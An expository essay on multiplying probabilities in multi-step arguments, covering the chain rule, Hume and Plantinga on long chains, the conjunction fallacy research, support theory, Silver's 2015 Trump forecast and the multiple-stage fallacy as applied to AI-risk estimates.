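Premises can depend on one another even if none causes another, because they may all depend on something the estimator doesn't know. Suppose a flood will catch a town unprepared only if five things go wrong: the spillway gates jam, the standby generator doesn't start, the water gauge misreads, nobody can reach the duty engineer, and the sirens stay silent. A visitor doesn't know whether the power company looks after its equipment and staff. Each failure has a probability of 0.9 if the company is neglectful and 0.1 if it is careful. The visitor thinks the two cases are equally likely and treats the failures as independent within each.

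Each failure taken alone has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If the visitor multiplies five of these together, the result is about 0.03. But the company is either neglectful or careful throughout, so the correct calculation works out the conjunction in each case and then averages:

P(all five) = 0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ = 0.5 × 0.59049 + 0.5 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.30

The correct answer is more than nine times the product. The chain rule gives it too, if the visitor uses the right conditional probabilities. The first failure has a probability of 0.5, of which 0.45 comes from the case of the neglectful company. Supposing that the gates have jammed, the visitor should therefore be 0.45/0.5 = 0.9 sure that the company is neglectful. The probability that the generator also fails is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, not 0.5. The later failures work in the same way:

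| Failure | Credence in neglect before this failure | Probability of this failure given the earlier ones | Probability of all failures so far | The same, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Generator | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Gauge | 0.988 | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Engineer | 0.9986 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Sirens | 0.9998 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

By the fifth step, the conditional probability is 0.90, although the same failure taken alone has a probability of 0.5. Most of the reduction happens at the first step, because the visitor learns most of what they needed to know about the company from the first failure. It is easy to use 0.5 at every step by mistake, because 0.5 is the correct probability of the sirens failing, considered on its own. The chain rule uses the probability that the sirens fail given that the gates, generator, gauge and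 engineer have already failed.

The error is even larger when the bad case is unlikely. If the visitor thinks there is only a 0.1 chance that the company is neglectful, each failure alone has a probability of 0.18, and multiplying the five probabilities gives about 0.0002. The correct figure is 0.1 × 0.59, or about 0.06, roughly 300 times as high. Engineers must account for such shared causes when they estimate the risk of reactor accidents, and one criticism of multi-stage estimates of AI risk is that they omit them.

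A common factor raises the probability of the best outcome as well as the worst. In the original example, the probability that all five safeguards *work* is also 0.30, so someone who multiplied five probabilities of 0.5 would underestimate both outcomes by the same amount.

### Why the product is only a lower bound on the conclusion

Even a correct product gives the probability of the premises, not of the conclusion, which may be true even if a premise is false. Let C be the conclusion and A the claim that all the premises are true. In a valid argument P(C|A) is 1, so the law of total probability gives:

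P(C) = P(A) + P(C|not A) × (1 − P(A))

The second term can't be negative, so P(C) is at least P(A). To find out how much higher it is, someone has to estimate how likely the conclusion is when at least one premise is false.

For the dam, the second term is the 0.015 that the pump route added to the engineer's 0.05. It is the product of 0.95, the probability that the flood chain is not completed, and about 0.016, the probability that the dam fails in that case. The correction is small here, but it would be large if the dam often failed in other ways, and estimating the three original steps more carefully would not show whether it does.

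So showing that an argument's premises have a joint probability of 0.05 doesn't show that its conclusion has a probability of 0.05. The same is true of arguments for safety. Suppose someone argues that the town is safe because the forecasters will see the storm, the operators will lower the reservoir and the sirens will work. Even if these three claims have a joint probability of only 0.3, the town may still be very likely to survive, since on the engineer's figures there is a 0.6 chance that no large flood comes in the next fifty years.

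The second term is zero only when the conclusion can't be true unless every premise is true. This happens when the conclusion claims that the whole sequence will occur, as in "a flood will come, overtop the dam and breach it".

If the argument isn't valid, even the lower bound fails. In Edgington's first example, if you are 90% sure that Mary will get a higher mark than John in a test, and 80% sure that John will get a higher mark than Sue, you must be at least 70% sure that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue. But in her second, if you are 90% sure that Mary will beat John at tennis and 80% sure that John will beat Sue, you can consistently think that Mary has no chance against Sue. The argument about marks is valid, but the one about tennis isn't, because Mary can beat John and John can beat Sue without Mary being able to beat Sue. Someone who multiplies the probabilities of the premises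 in an invalid argument must also multiply by P(C|A), the probability of the conclusion if the premises are all true, which may be low.

### Hume on long chains of reasoning

Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether a long chain of reasoning must lose its force. In *Of Unphilosophical Probability*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume considers the evidence that Julius Caesar existed, which reached modern readers through witnesses, historians and a long series of copyists and printers. If each link weakens the evidence a little, all ancient history should eventually become impossible to believe. Hume reports that others had used this reasoning in a well-known argument against Christianity.

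Hume thought it absurd that later generations could come to doubt Caesar's existence because the evidence had passed through a long chain of copies. He answered that the links are all of the same kind, since each depends on the fidelity of printers and copyists, and "after we know one we know all of them." His point was psychological, since he thought the mind moves easily along similar steps and the belief therefore stays vivid.

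In terms of probability, the answer is partly right. If the main doubt is whether copyists in general are reliable, that doubt is a common factor, like the neglectful company, and should be counted once, not at every link in the chain. But if each copyist independently has a 1% chance of spoiling the text, the chance that a hundred copies are all faithful is about 0.37, however similar the copyists are. That figure is only a lower bound on the probability that Caesar existed, because he could have existed even if a copyist spoiled the text about him.

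Hume took the idea of repeated doubt further in another section of the *Treatise*, "Of scepticism with regard to reason". He starts from the fact that people make mistakes even in arithmetic. Merchants don't rely on their accountants' skill alone, and a mathematician grows more confident in a proof each time he runs over it. Anyone who judges that a result is probably right should therefore allow for errors in that judgement, then for errors in the allowance, and so on indefinitely. Each allowance lowers the probability, until "nothing of the original probability" is left. Hume concluded that belief can't rest on reason alone, since people go on believing even when they can find no error in this argument. He didn't conclude that they should give up their beliefs.

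The philosopher David Stove called this argument "the worst ever conceived by a man of genius". Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2020) identify a mathematical mistake in the usual reading of the argument. Let A be the claim that the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 add up to 500,500, let B be the claim that A is probably true, let C be the claim that B is probably true, and so on. Several commentators calculated P(A) as P(A|B) × P(B), then replaced P(B) with P(B|C) × P(C), and so on, producing an endless product of numbers below 1. This leaves out the possibility that A is true and B is false. The correct formula, the law of total probability, includes that possibility by adding P(A|not-B) × P(not-B).

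Peijnenburg and Atkinson suppose that each claim has a probability of 0.9 if the next one is true and 0.5 if it is false. If B is certain, P(A) is 0.9. If B is in doubt but C is certain, P(B) falls to 0.9 and P(A) to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.86. One more doubt lowers P(A) to 0.844. Each doubt takes away less than the one before, and P(A) settles at 5/6. That is the number p for which another round of doubt changes nothing:

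p = 0.9p + 0.5(1 − p), so p = 0.5/0.6 = 5/6

With other numbers, further doubts can even raise the probability. What shrinks to nothing is the influence of the more distant doubts.

This result depends on the 0.5. If A had no chance of being true when B was false, and likewise for every later pair, the second term would vanish, the sum would become a product, and P(A) would fall towards zero, as Hume feared. This doesn't happen with doubts about one's own judgement, because a calculation can be right even if the person who did it is unreliable. It can happen in a chain of events, such as when a breach requires overtopping and overtopping requires a flood, so that each uncertain step lowers the probability of the breach.

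### Plantinga's "dwindling probabilities"

In 2000, the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, himself a Christian, multiplied probabilities in this way to argue against attempts to establish Christian doctrine from historical evidence. Swinburne's *Response to Plantinga's Argument from "Dwindling Probabilities"* lists the steps: God exists; God would make some kind of revelation to humanity; Jesus's teachings can sensibly be extended to the central Christian doctrines; Jesus rose from the dead; in raising him, God endorsed his teachings; and Jesus founded a church which teaches those doctrines and which God preserves from error. Plantinga gave these steps conditional probabilities of around 0.8 or 0.9, which he considered generous, and their product was 0.35. He concluded that a historical case couldn't make the doctrines very probable.

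Plantinga multiplied conditional probabilities, so he didn't mistakenly assume that the steps were independent. He also acknowledged that the probability of the doctrines is "equal to or greater than" the product. Swinburne replies that Plantinga didn't develop this point, although the doctrines could be true even if some of the steps were false. This possibility adds only a limited amount to the probability, because some of the steps, such as the resurrection, are themselves part of the doctrines.

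Swinburne also denies that long chains must end in low probabilities. Suppose someone examines a random 90 out of 100 widgets and finds them all red. The probability that all 100 are red might reasonably be 0.9. By the chain rule, that figure is a product of ten factors, one for each remaining widget, so the factors must average about 0.99. They can be that high because the widgets probably have a common origin, so each red one makes it more likely that the next is red. But the example doesn't show that Plantinga's steps deserve factors of 0.99, because that depends on how strongly each step supports the next.

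Another reply concerns evidence introduced partway through an argument. In *Of Generic Gods and Generic Men*, McGrew (2018) restates an objection to Plantinga that she and Timothy McGrew had developed in earlier papers, including *On the historical argument* (2006). By her account, Plantinga treated the probability of God's existence, given general background knowledge, as an upper limit on the probability of the resurrection. The resurrection, understood as a miracle, requires a god, so it can't be more probable than God's existence *on the same evidence*. But testimony about the resurrection, if it is good evidence, also raises the probability that God exists, so the final probability of the resurrection can be higher than the initial probability of God's existence. McGrew says that Plantinga confused a prior probability, held before the specific evidence, with a posterior probability,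 held after it.

A resident might think there is a 0.01 chance that a large flood reaches the reservoir this year, and so at most a 0.01 chance that one arrives and breaches the dam. If the resident then sees a torrent carrying pieces of the dam down the valley, both probabilities rise, and the breach can become almost certain. The earlier figure of 0.01 for the flood then no longer limits the probability of a breach.

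Swinburne and McGrew disagree about whether Plantinga included all the evidence from the start. Swinburne thinks he did, and accepts that the probability must then fall as claims are added. The remedy on this reading is to make sure that the probability of God's existence already reflects the historical evidence. McGrew thinks Plantinga left the historical evidence out, and that the ceiling was a mistake. On either reading, a product of probabilities is a guide to what someone should believe now only if every factor takes account of what they know now.

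In 2009 the philosopher Thomas Crisp revived the argument in a form that avoids this mistake. He accepted that new evidence can raise the ceiling, but argued that in this case the increase is very small. By Bayes' rule, the increase depends on how much more probable the evidence is if God exists than if God doesn't. Crisp thought this ratio was impossible to judge or not far above 1, because the bare claim that some god exists gives little reason to expect reports of a resurrection. Even a ratio of 2 to 1 would raise an initial probability of 0.5 only to 0.67, while a ratio of 100 to 1 would raise it to 0.99.

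McGrew answers that a ratio can be large even if both of its parts are small or hard to estimate. She imagines receiving a friendly email about philosophy from a man in Croatia before she has heard of the country. She has no idea how likely such an email would be if Croatians existed, but it would still be strong evidence that they do, because it would be so surprising if they didn't. For the resurrection, she argues that the reports of Jesus's followers would be extremely improbable if there were no god. She recognises that a sceptic who thinks fraud, hallucination or storytelling could easily have produced those reports will disagree. The size of the ratio therefore depends on the historical evidence, and the number of steps in Plantinga's chain doesn't determine it.

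## How people judge compound events

People often judge a conjunction to be more probable than one of its parts, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. A story about a catastrophe is a conjunction, and adding a cause or a motive often makes it more convincing but less probable. People also give too little probability to possibilities that nobody has mentioned, which can lower their estimates.

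### The Linda problem

The best-known example comes from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983), which describes a fictional woman named Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Students ranked eight statements about her from most to least probable. One statement was that Linda is a bank teller, and another was that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement.

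Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so a person can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. Yet 89% of 88 undergraduates with no background in statistics ranked "feminist bank teller" as more probable, as did 85% of 32 doctoral students in decision science, who had taken several advanced courses in probability and statistics.

Tversky and Kahneman think people judged the statements by resemblance. Linda resembles a typical feminist much more than a typical bank teller, so adding "feminist" to "bank teller" improves the match. A separate group of students ranked the statements by how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each class, and their average ranks correlated almost perfectly (0.98) with the average probability ranks. When the description said only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone ranked the conjunction below both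 its parts.

Doctors made the same mistake about patients. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 hospital physicians short case descriptions. One described a woman with blood clots in her lung ten days after a gallbladder operation. Shortness of breath is typical of this condition, and partial paralysis is very unusual. Yet most of the doctors thought she was more likely to have both symptoms than to have partial paralysis. Across five such cases, the error rate averaged 91%.

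### Forecasts of floods and wars

Some of Tversky and Kahneman's other questions were closer to arguments about catastrophes. In 1982 they asked some people to estimate the probability that an outcome would occur in 1983, and others to estimate the probability of the same kind of outcome together with a cause.

| Outcome alone | Average estimate | Outcome with a cause | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
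| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union completely suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and the US and the Soviet Union completely suspend diplomatic relations | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption drops by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and US oil consumption drops by 30% | 0.36% |

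The question about floods went to 245 students. The other two went to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. The averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers. In every row, the longer description covers only some of the cases the shorter one covers, so it should have received the lower estimate. Among the forecasters, adding an invasion of Poland to the description more than tripled the average estimate.

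Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it easier to judge the probability of an effect given its cause than the probability of both together. The conditional probability is usually higher, so it raises their estimate of the conjunction. In the dam example, the probability of a breach is 0.5 once water runs over the crest, but the probability of the whole chain from flood to breach is only 0.05. A listener who is thinking about water pouring over the dam may give an answer between the two.

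Another experiment supports the idea that the causal link matters. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students that a health survey had picked a man, Mr F., at random. They asked which was more probable, that he had had a heart attack or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second answer is always wrong, but 58% chose it. For a new group of 90 students, they changed the longer statement to say that Mr F. had had a heart attack and a different man, Mr G., was over 55. The error rate fell to 29%. The separate probabilities were the same, but Mr G.'s age could not explain Mr F.'s heart attack.

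Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. In one problem, students read about a businessman with a conviction for smuggling who was under police investigation. They ranked "killed one of his employees to prevent him from talking to the police" as more likely, relative to other possible crimes, than "killed one of his employees". The shorter claim also covers killings for other reasons, such as revenge or self-defence.

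The forecasts are inconsistent, but they don't show which estimate is wrong. The forecasters may have overrated the story about Poland, or those who considered only a diplomatic rupture may have failed to think of Poland, making their estimate of 0.14% too low. Lowering the estimate for the longer description to 0.14% or below would make the two consistent, but so would raising the estimate for the shorter one to 0.47% or above. So finding the conjunction fallacy in an argument for a catastrophe shows that the detailed story deserves less credence than the bare outcome, but not that the outcome is improbable.

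### Do people misunderstand the question?

Many psychologists have objected that people in these experiments were sensibly answering a different question. When "bank teller" appears next to "feminist bank teller", a reader may take it to mean a bank teller who is *not* a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by changing the short statement to say Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the feminist movement. Of 75 students, 57% still gave the conjunction a higher rating. In the study of doctors, Tversky and Kahneman asked 62 of them whether they had assumed that a listed symptom was the patient's only one, and 60 said they had not.

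The word "probable" may also mislead people. Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig, psychologists who have long criticised this research, point out that in ordinary speech it can mean "plausible" or "well supported by the evidence". Linda's description is irrelevant if the question is about mathematical probability, because a conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts, whatever she is like. A reader who assumes that the experimenter included the description for a reason will look for a meaning of "probable" that makes the description relevant.

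To avoid the word "probability", Tversky and Kahneman asked students to bet on 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Students chose a sequence and would win $25 if it appeared anywhere in the rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence can't appear without the shorter one, so it is never the better bet. But its proportion of green is closer to the die's, and 65% of the 125 students who played for real money chose it.

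The meaning of "probable" does not easily explain that result, though wording has some effect. In the Linda problem, the error rate fell from 85% when students chose the more probable statement to 56% when they chose which statement to bet on.

Gigerenzer (1991) has a more basic objection. On the view that probability means frequency in a long series, a single event such as Linda's choice of career has no probability, so nobody can break the laws of probability by ranking statements about her. He expects people to reason much better about frequencies. Tversky and Kahneman had found a similar effect when they asked students about a health survey of men. 65% of students gave the higher figure to the conjunction when asked what *percentage* of the men had had a heart attack and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, but only 25% did when asked *how many of 100 men* fell into each group.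 The rate fell to 11% when students were also asked how many of the men were over 55.

Kahneman and Hertwig later tested their disagreement together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) used frequency questions and phrases that Hertwig had proposed to remove the ambiguity of "and". The conjunction effect depended on the wording and arrangement of the questions, but asking about frequencies did not reliably eliminate it, and the two sides still interpreted the results differently.

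Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) repeated the Linda experiment in *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*. Fewer people made the error when a correct answer earned a small payment, and the rate fell much further when people could discuss the question in groups of two or three. This suggests that many people can see the mistake once they have a reason to look for it or someone to point it out.

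The objections therefore apply most strongly to direct comparisons like the one about Linda, and less to the forecasts, where nobody saw both versions. A student who reads only about "a massive flood somewhere in North America" has no reason to exclude floods caused by earthquakes. Payment and discussion would probably reduce errors less here too, because participants can't compare the two descriptions. People reading a scenario about a future disaster usually see only one description as well. Gigerenzer's objection to single-event probabilities applies to the forecasts, but anyone who accepts it must also reject every numerical estimate of an unprecedented catastrophe, whether alarming or reassuring.

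None of these error rates shows how often people make the mistake in everyday life. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce it.

### Several steps and several routes

People can also misjudge a conjunction without ranking it above one of its parts. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of events. Their choices suggested that they judged a compound event to be about as probable as its components. As a result, they overestimated the probability of conjunctions and underestimated that of disjunctions.

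The two errors can occur in judgements about the same plan. Suppose a rescue has ten steps, each with an independent 0.95 chance of going right. The probability that all ten go right and the rescue succeeds is 0.95^10, or about 0.60, so the probability that at least one goes wrong and the rescue fails is about 0.40. Someone whose estimate of success stays close to 0.95, or whose estimate of failure stays close to 0.05, will be far too confident in the plan. *Judgment under Uncertainty*, an earlier paper by Tversky and Kahneman, describes the general tendency as anchoring, in which people start from an initial value and adjust it too little.

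Whether people overestimate or underestimate the probability of a catastrophe therefore depends on how its causes combine. They tend to overestimate it when ten safeguards must all fail and each is likely to, and to underestimate it when any one of ten unlikely faults is enough. Tversky and Kahneman warn of this when they discuss scenarios, noting that a plan's success is easy to describe as a sequence of likely steps, while the plan can fail in many ways, each of them unlikely.

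Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people very often judge "A or B" to be less likely than one of the two events alone, and that this was not because they read "or" as "one but not both". Carlson and Yates suggest that people do something like averaging the two probabilities, which would also explain why people overestimate the probability of "A and B". Suppose a large flood has a probability of 0.4 and mishandled pumps have a probability of 0.05. The average is 0.225, which is too high for "a flood *and* mishandled pumps" and too low for "a flood *or* mishandled pumps".

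Averaging can't be the whole explanation, however. Tversky and Kahneman told 96 students about a college runner whose best mile that season was 4:06. Almost half (48%) judged that he was more likely to run the second half in under 1:55 *and* finish in under four minutes than to do either one. An average of two numbers can't be higher than both. The connection between the two events seems to have raised the estimate here, since a fast second half would explain a fast finish.

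### Causes that are missing from a list

Engineers often use fault trees, diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) studied how people use one for a car that won't start. The full tree had branches for the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and all other problems. One group of experienced mechanics saw this tree, imagined 100 cases of a car that wouldn't start, and estimated how many belonged under each branch. Another group saw a tree with three of the main branches missing.

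The faults in the missing branches still happen, so the second group should have moved all those cases to "all other problems". They moved too few, as did college students who did the same task. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a branch more weight when it appeared as two separate branches.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offer a general account of such results. They propose that people assign probabilities to *descriptions* of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Let A and B be two descriptions, exactly one of which is true. The judged probability of A rather than B is:

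P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A) is the support for A, meaning how strong the evidence for A seems to the person judging. Suppose that A covers two possibilities, A₁ and A₂, which can't both happen. Tversky and Koehler assume that mentioning them can raise the support for A but not lower it, and that judging them separately can raise it further:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Unpacking an event means listing the ways it could happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "the dam fails" has a support of 1 and "the dam survives" has a support of 9. The judged probability of failure is its share of the total support, 1/10, or 0.1. If an engineer describes failure of the same dam as "a flood, mishandled pumps, an earthquake, internal erosion or anything else destroys the dam", and the support for failure rises to 2, its judged probability becomes 2/11, or about 0.18. If the engineer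 instead lists the ways the same dam could survive, and the support for survival rises from 9 to 15, the judged probability of failure falls to 1/16, or about 0.06.

Listing possibilities can have this effect by reminding people of ones they had forgotten, or by making them pay more attention to ones they already knew about. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found signs of both among doctors.

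In one study, 59 hospital doctors at Stanford considered the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list, which also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. Doctors with the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although together these covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the short list. The estimate for gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

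Forgetting can't explain another of their results. They told 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack, and each physician estimated the probability of one outcome:

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives for one to ten years | 55% |
| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |
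| Total | 164% |

Exactly one of these outcomes will happen, so their probabilities should add up to 100%. The doctors could hardly have forgotten that the man might live for five years, but they gave too much weight to whichever period they were asked about. Each group also overestimated the probability of its outcome compared with published medical records.

Redelmeier and colleagues gave the same case to 149 medical students. Half estimated the chance that the patient would survive his hospital stay, and half the chance that he would die. The averages were 78% and 21%, a total of 99%. If people simply exaggerated the probability of whatever they were asked about, the total should have been more than 100%. Support theory predicts this result. In its formula, P(A, B) and P(B, A) always add up to 1, and totals above 1 appear only when someone divides the possibilities into three or more parts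 and judges each against all the rest.

Unpacking also affected people's decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues described a woman with a fever and a headache to 148 medical students, and added that many diagnoses were possible. When the researchers named only sinusitis, 20% of the students recommended a brain scan. When they also named four more serious conditions, 32% did.

Listing examples of an event doesn't always raise people's estimate of its probability. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski compared short descriptions of events with descriptions that listed examples, and varied how typical the examples were. They did not find the effect that support theory predicts. They hypothesize that people interpret a category in terms of its typical members. Someone who reads "a natural disaster" may already be thinking of floods and earthquakes, so naming them adds little. On this view, a list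 of far-fetched examples could even lower the estimate, because it would draw attention away from the likely ones.

### Three ways to describe the same danger

The resident and the engineer from the dam dispute can lead listeners to different estimates of the same danger by describing it differently. If the resident tells a detailed story, with a storm, a jammed gate and an engineer asleep by the telephone, each detail makes the disaster easier to picture, so listeners are likely to overestimate the probability of that story. The story may also raise their estimate of the probability that the dam will fail for any reason, which could be justified if they had never thought of a jammed gate.

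A list of required steps tends to have the opposite effect if the engineer gives each step a probability and multiplies them. Multiplying corrects the error Bar-Hillel found, because the engineer no longer guesses the product, but it also compounds any underestimate of the steps. If five steps each have a true conditional probability of 0.95, their joint probability is about 0.77, but if the engineer gives each step 0.8, the product is about 0.33.

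Support theory gives one reason to expect such underestimates. A step such as "the operators fail to lower the reservoir in time" can happen in many ways, but the list names none of them, so the step may seem less probable than it is. This is an inference, because in the experiments people unpacked diagnoses and outcomes rather than required steps. Reluctance to assign very high probabilities, which Carlsmith raised as an objection to his own method, would lower the product further.

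Listing the separate routes to a disaster pushes up the estimate of its probability. If the engineer asks separate specialists about floods, pumps, earthquakes and erosion, each will concentrate on one danger and may overrate it, as the Tel Aviv doctors did. The total will then be too high even if every specialist is honest and well informed. The doctors' mistake was easy to see because their four outcomes covered every possibility, so the probabilities had to add up to 100%. There is no known total for checking the probabilities of the routes to a dam failure or to human extinction.

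A short list can have the opposite effect and make people neglect the routes it omits, as the mechanics did. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at a similar level of detail, instead of comparing one specific diagnosis with "everything else". For the dam, that means describing the ways it could survive as carefully as the ways it could fail.

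## The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver, who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. "Trump's Six Stages of Doom" listed the stages Trump would have to get through: a free-for-all among the candidates, a period of heightened scrutiny, the first contests in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates and an endgame. Silver thought Trump had at best a 50% chance at each stage. Multiplying the six 50% chances gives 1/64, or about 1.6%.

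Trump won the nomination, and the forecast became the standard example of the multiple-stage fallacy, the alleged error of making a claim look improbable by splitting it into many stages and multiplying middling probabilities. Critics often allege this error when someone multiplies probabilities to reach a low probability of catastrophe from AI. They disagree about whether the method itself is at fault or only the numbers people put into it.

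### Silver's forecast

By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages, and prediction markets, where the prices of bets serve as probabilities, gave him a 75% chance of the nomination. Silver had given each of the two remaining stages a probability of 0.5, which would have made Trump's chance 25% at most. A price of 75% implies something like 0.8 for collecting enough delegates and 0.9 for then getting through the convention.

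The bettors knew that Trump had passed four stages, how he had done it, and which rivals had dropped out. But Silver could have anticipated some of this in August by asking what the race would look like if Trump were still winning the following March. In that case, voters probably liked him much more than Silver supposed and would probably keep voting for him.

Correcting the last two stages is not enough to fix the forecast. With 0.5 for each of the first four stages and 0.75 for the last two together, the product is 0.047, still below 5%. The MetaFilter post *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016) quotes Silver's later judgment that 2% or 5% had been too low and that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. Six stages at about 0.7 each would give 12%, more than seven times the result with 0.5 each.

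The stages may not have been the main cause of the error. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes Silver's admission that the early forecasts did not come from a statistical model. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agreed and added that the data had long pointed towards Trump, but Silver had gone beyond them. According to Morris (2016), Silver's team at first compared Trump with Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann, whose campaigns had collapsed. Anyone who grouped Trump with them would have given him a low probability without using stages.

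Morris also reports that Silver still gave Trump only a 12% or 13% chance in early January 2016. No state had voted yet, so Trump had passed at most two stages, and his chance under the six-stage scheme would have been at most 1/16, or about 6%. Silver was already raising his estimate faster than his stages implied.

Trump's win is evidence that 2% was wrong, but not proof, since events with that probability happen one time in fifty. Someone who thought in August that 2% and 12% were equally likely to be the right figure should, after the win, consider 12% six times as likely as 2%.

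### Yudkowsky's three faults

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, named the fallacy. He found three faults in estimates like Silver's. Jeff Kaufman, a blogger whose work Yudkowsky had criticised, quotes his criticisms in full in *Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016).

One fault is failing to update each stage's probability on the assumption that the earlier stages happened, although the chain rule requires it. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had imagined Trump collecting delegates in the world Silver expected, rather than in the surprising world where Trump had already won the early contests. Knowing the rule may not be enough to prevent this, because people change their minds less when they suppose that something surprising has happened than when they see it happen.

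Another fault is leaving out alternative routes to the outcome, which makes the product only a lower bound on its probability. Yudkowsky did not think this had mattered much in Silver's case.

The remaining fault is that people tend to choose middling probabilities. Anyone who won't go above 0.8 for a single stage will reach a low overall probability if there are enough stages, and a sceptic who wants that result has a reason to list more of them. Yudkowsky thought that people who have read about overconfidence are especially prone to this, because they have learned that events given a 90% chance often fail to happen and so are reluctant to write 0.9 even where it is correct. He advised against estimating probabilities in stages at all.

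A 2023 LessWrong post argued that people overrate the problem of missing routes to a conclusion and underrate the problem of updating too little on earlier premises. Its example was Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI. Five premises can be true or false in 32 combinations, so in principle a catastrophe could happen in many ways without all five being true. The post argued that in practice most of the probability of catastrophe lies in the one combination where they all hold, because the conclusion would be hard to reach otherwise.

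The post's explanation of weak updating goes beyond Yudkowsky's. People often estimate the risk from AI because somebody else thinks it is high. If the early stages then turn out as that pessimist expected, the sceptic has also learned that the pessimist's way of thinking predicts well, and should trust it more about the later stages. The post compares this to a trader who bets against Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday, and loses each time. By Thursday the trader should hesitate to bet against Boeing, even without knowing what the market understood better.

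As evidence, the post compared the probabilities that reviewers of Carlsmith's report had given to its stages. Of the 15 correlations between pairs of stages, 13 were positive, so reviewers who gave one stage a high probability tended to give the others high probabilities too. The post warned readers to put almost no weight on this, partly because the 15 correlations are not independent. Also, the pattern shows that reviewers have general outlooks that affect all their answers, but a reviewer with such an outlook can still condition every stage correctly.

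### A probability of 0.9 in twenty-four pieces

Suppose a claim deserves a probability of 0.9, and someone who wants it to look doubtful rewrites it as a conjunction of 24 smaller claims. The listener gives each one a seemingly generous probability of 0.95, supposing the earlier ones are true. The product, 0.95²⁴, is about 0.29, so a claim that was very likely true now seems more likely false than true. This example comes from a LessWrong dialogue between two invented characters, one pessimistic about AI and the other sceptical.

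To get back to 0.9, the 24 factors would have to average about 0.996:

0.9^(1/24) ≈ 0.9956

The listener's doubt about each step was 0.05, and the correct doubt averages about 0.0044, less than a tenth as much. Few people can feel the difference between the two. The table gives the same calculation for fewer steps.

| Number of steps | Factor needed at each step for a total of 0.9 | Total if each step gets 0.95 |
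|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.949 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.983 | 0.74 |
| 12 | 0.991 | 0.54 |
| 24 | 0.996 | 0.29 |

Giving each step a probability of 0.95 is almost exactly right when the claim is split into two steps but badly wrong when it is split into 24, although it looks equally cautious in both cases. The multiple-stage fallacy occurs when someone splits a claim into more steps without moving the probability of each step closer to 1.

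The factors need not be equal. If the 24 claims all depend on one underlying fact, the first might have a probability of 0.9 and the other 23 might be practically certain if the first is true. The sceptic in the dialogue concludes that when a list gives a sensible answer only if every number looks absurdly extreme, the steps are probably not separate questions, and the list is a bad way to divide up the problem.

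But a low product isn't enough to show whether this has happened. Some conclusions do require 24 uncertain steps to all hold, and for them 0.29 may be correct or too high. Telling the two cases apart requires checking how much the early steps, if true, change the probability of the later ones.

### In defence of multiplying

One commenter on the dialogue joked about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the mistaken belief that the chain rule is false. The commenter thought Yudkowsky had noticed something real, but many readers remembered the name and forgot the explanation. On this view, the mistakes are treating optional stages as required, and conditioning badly so that the probabilities come out too low. To make an objection, a critic who says "multiple-stage fallacy" therefore also has to name a stage that isn't needed, or a factor that is too low, and say why.

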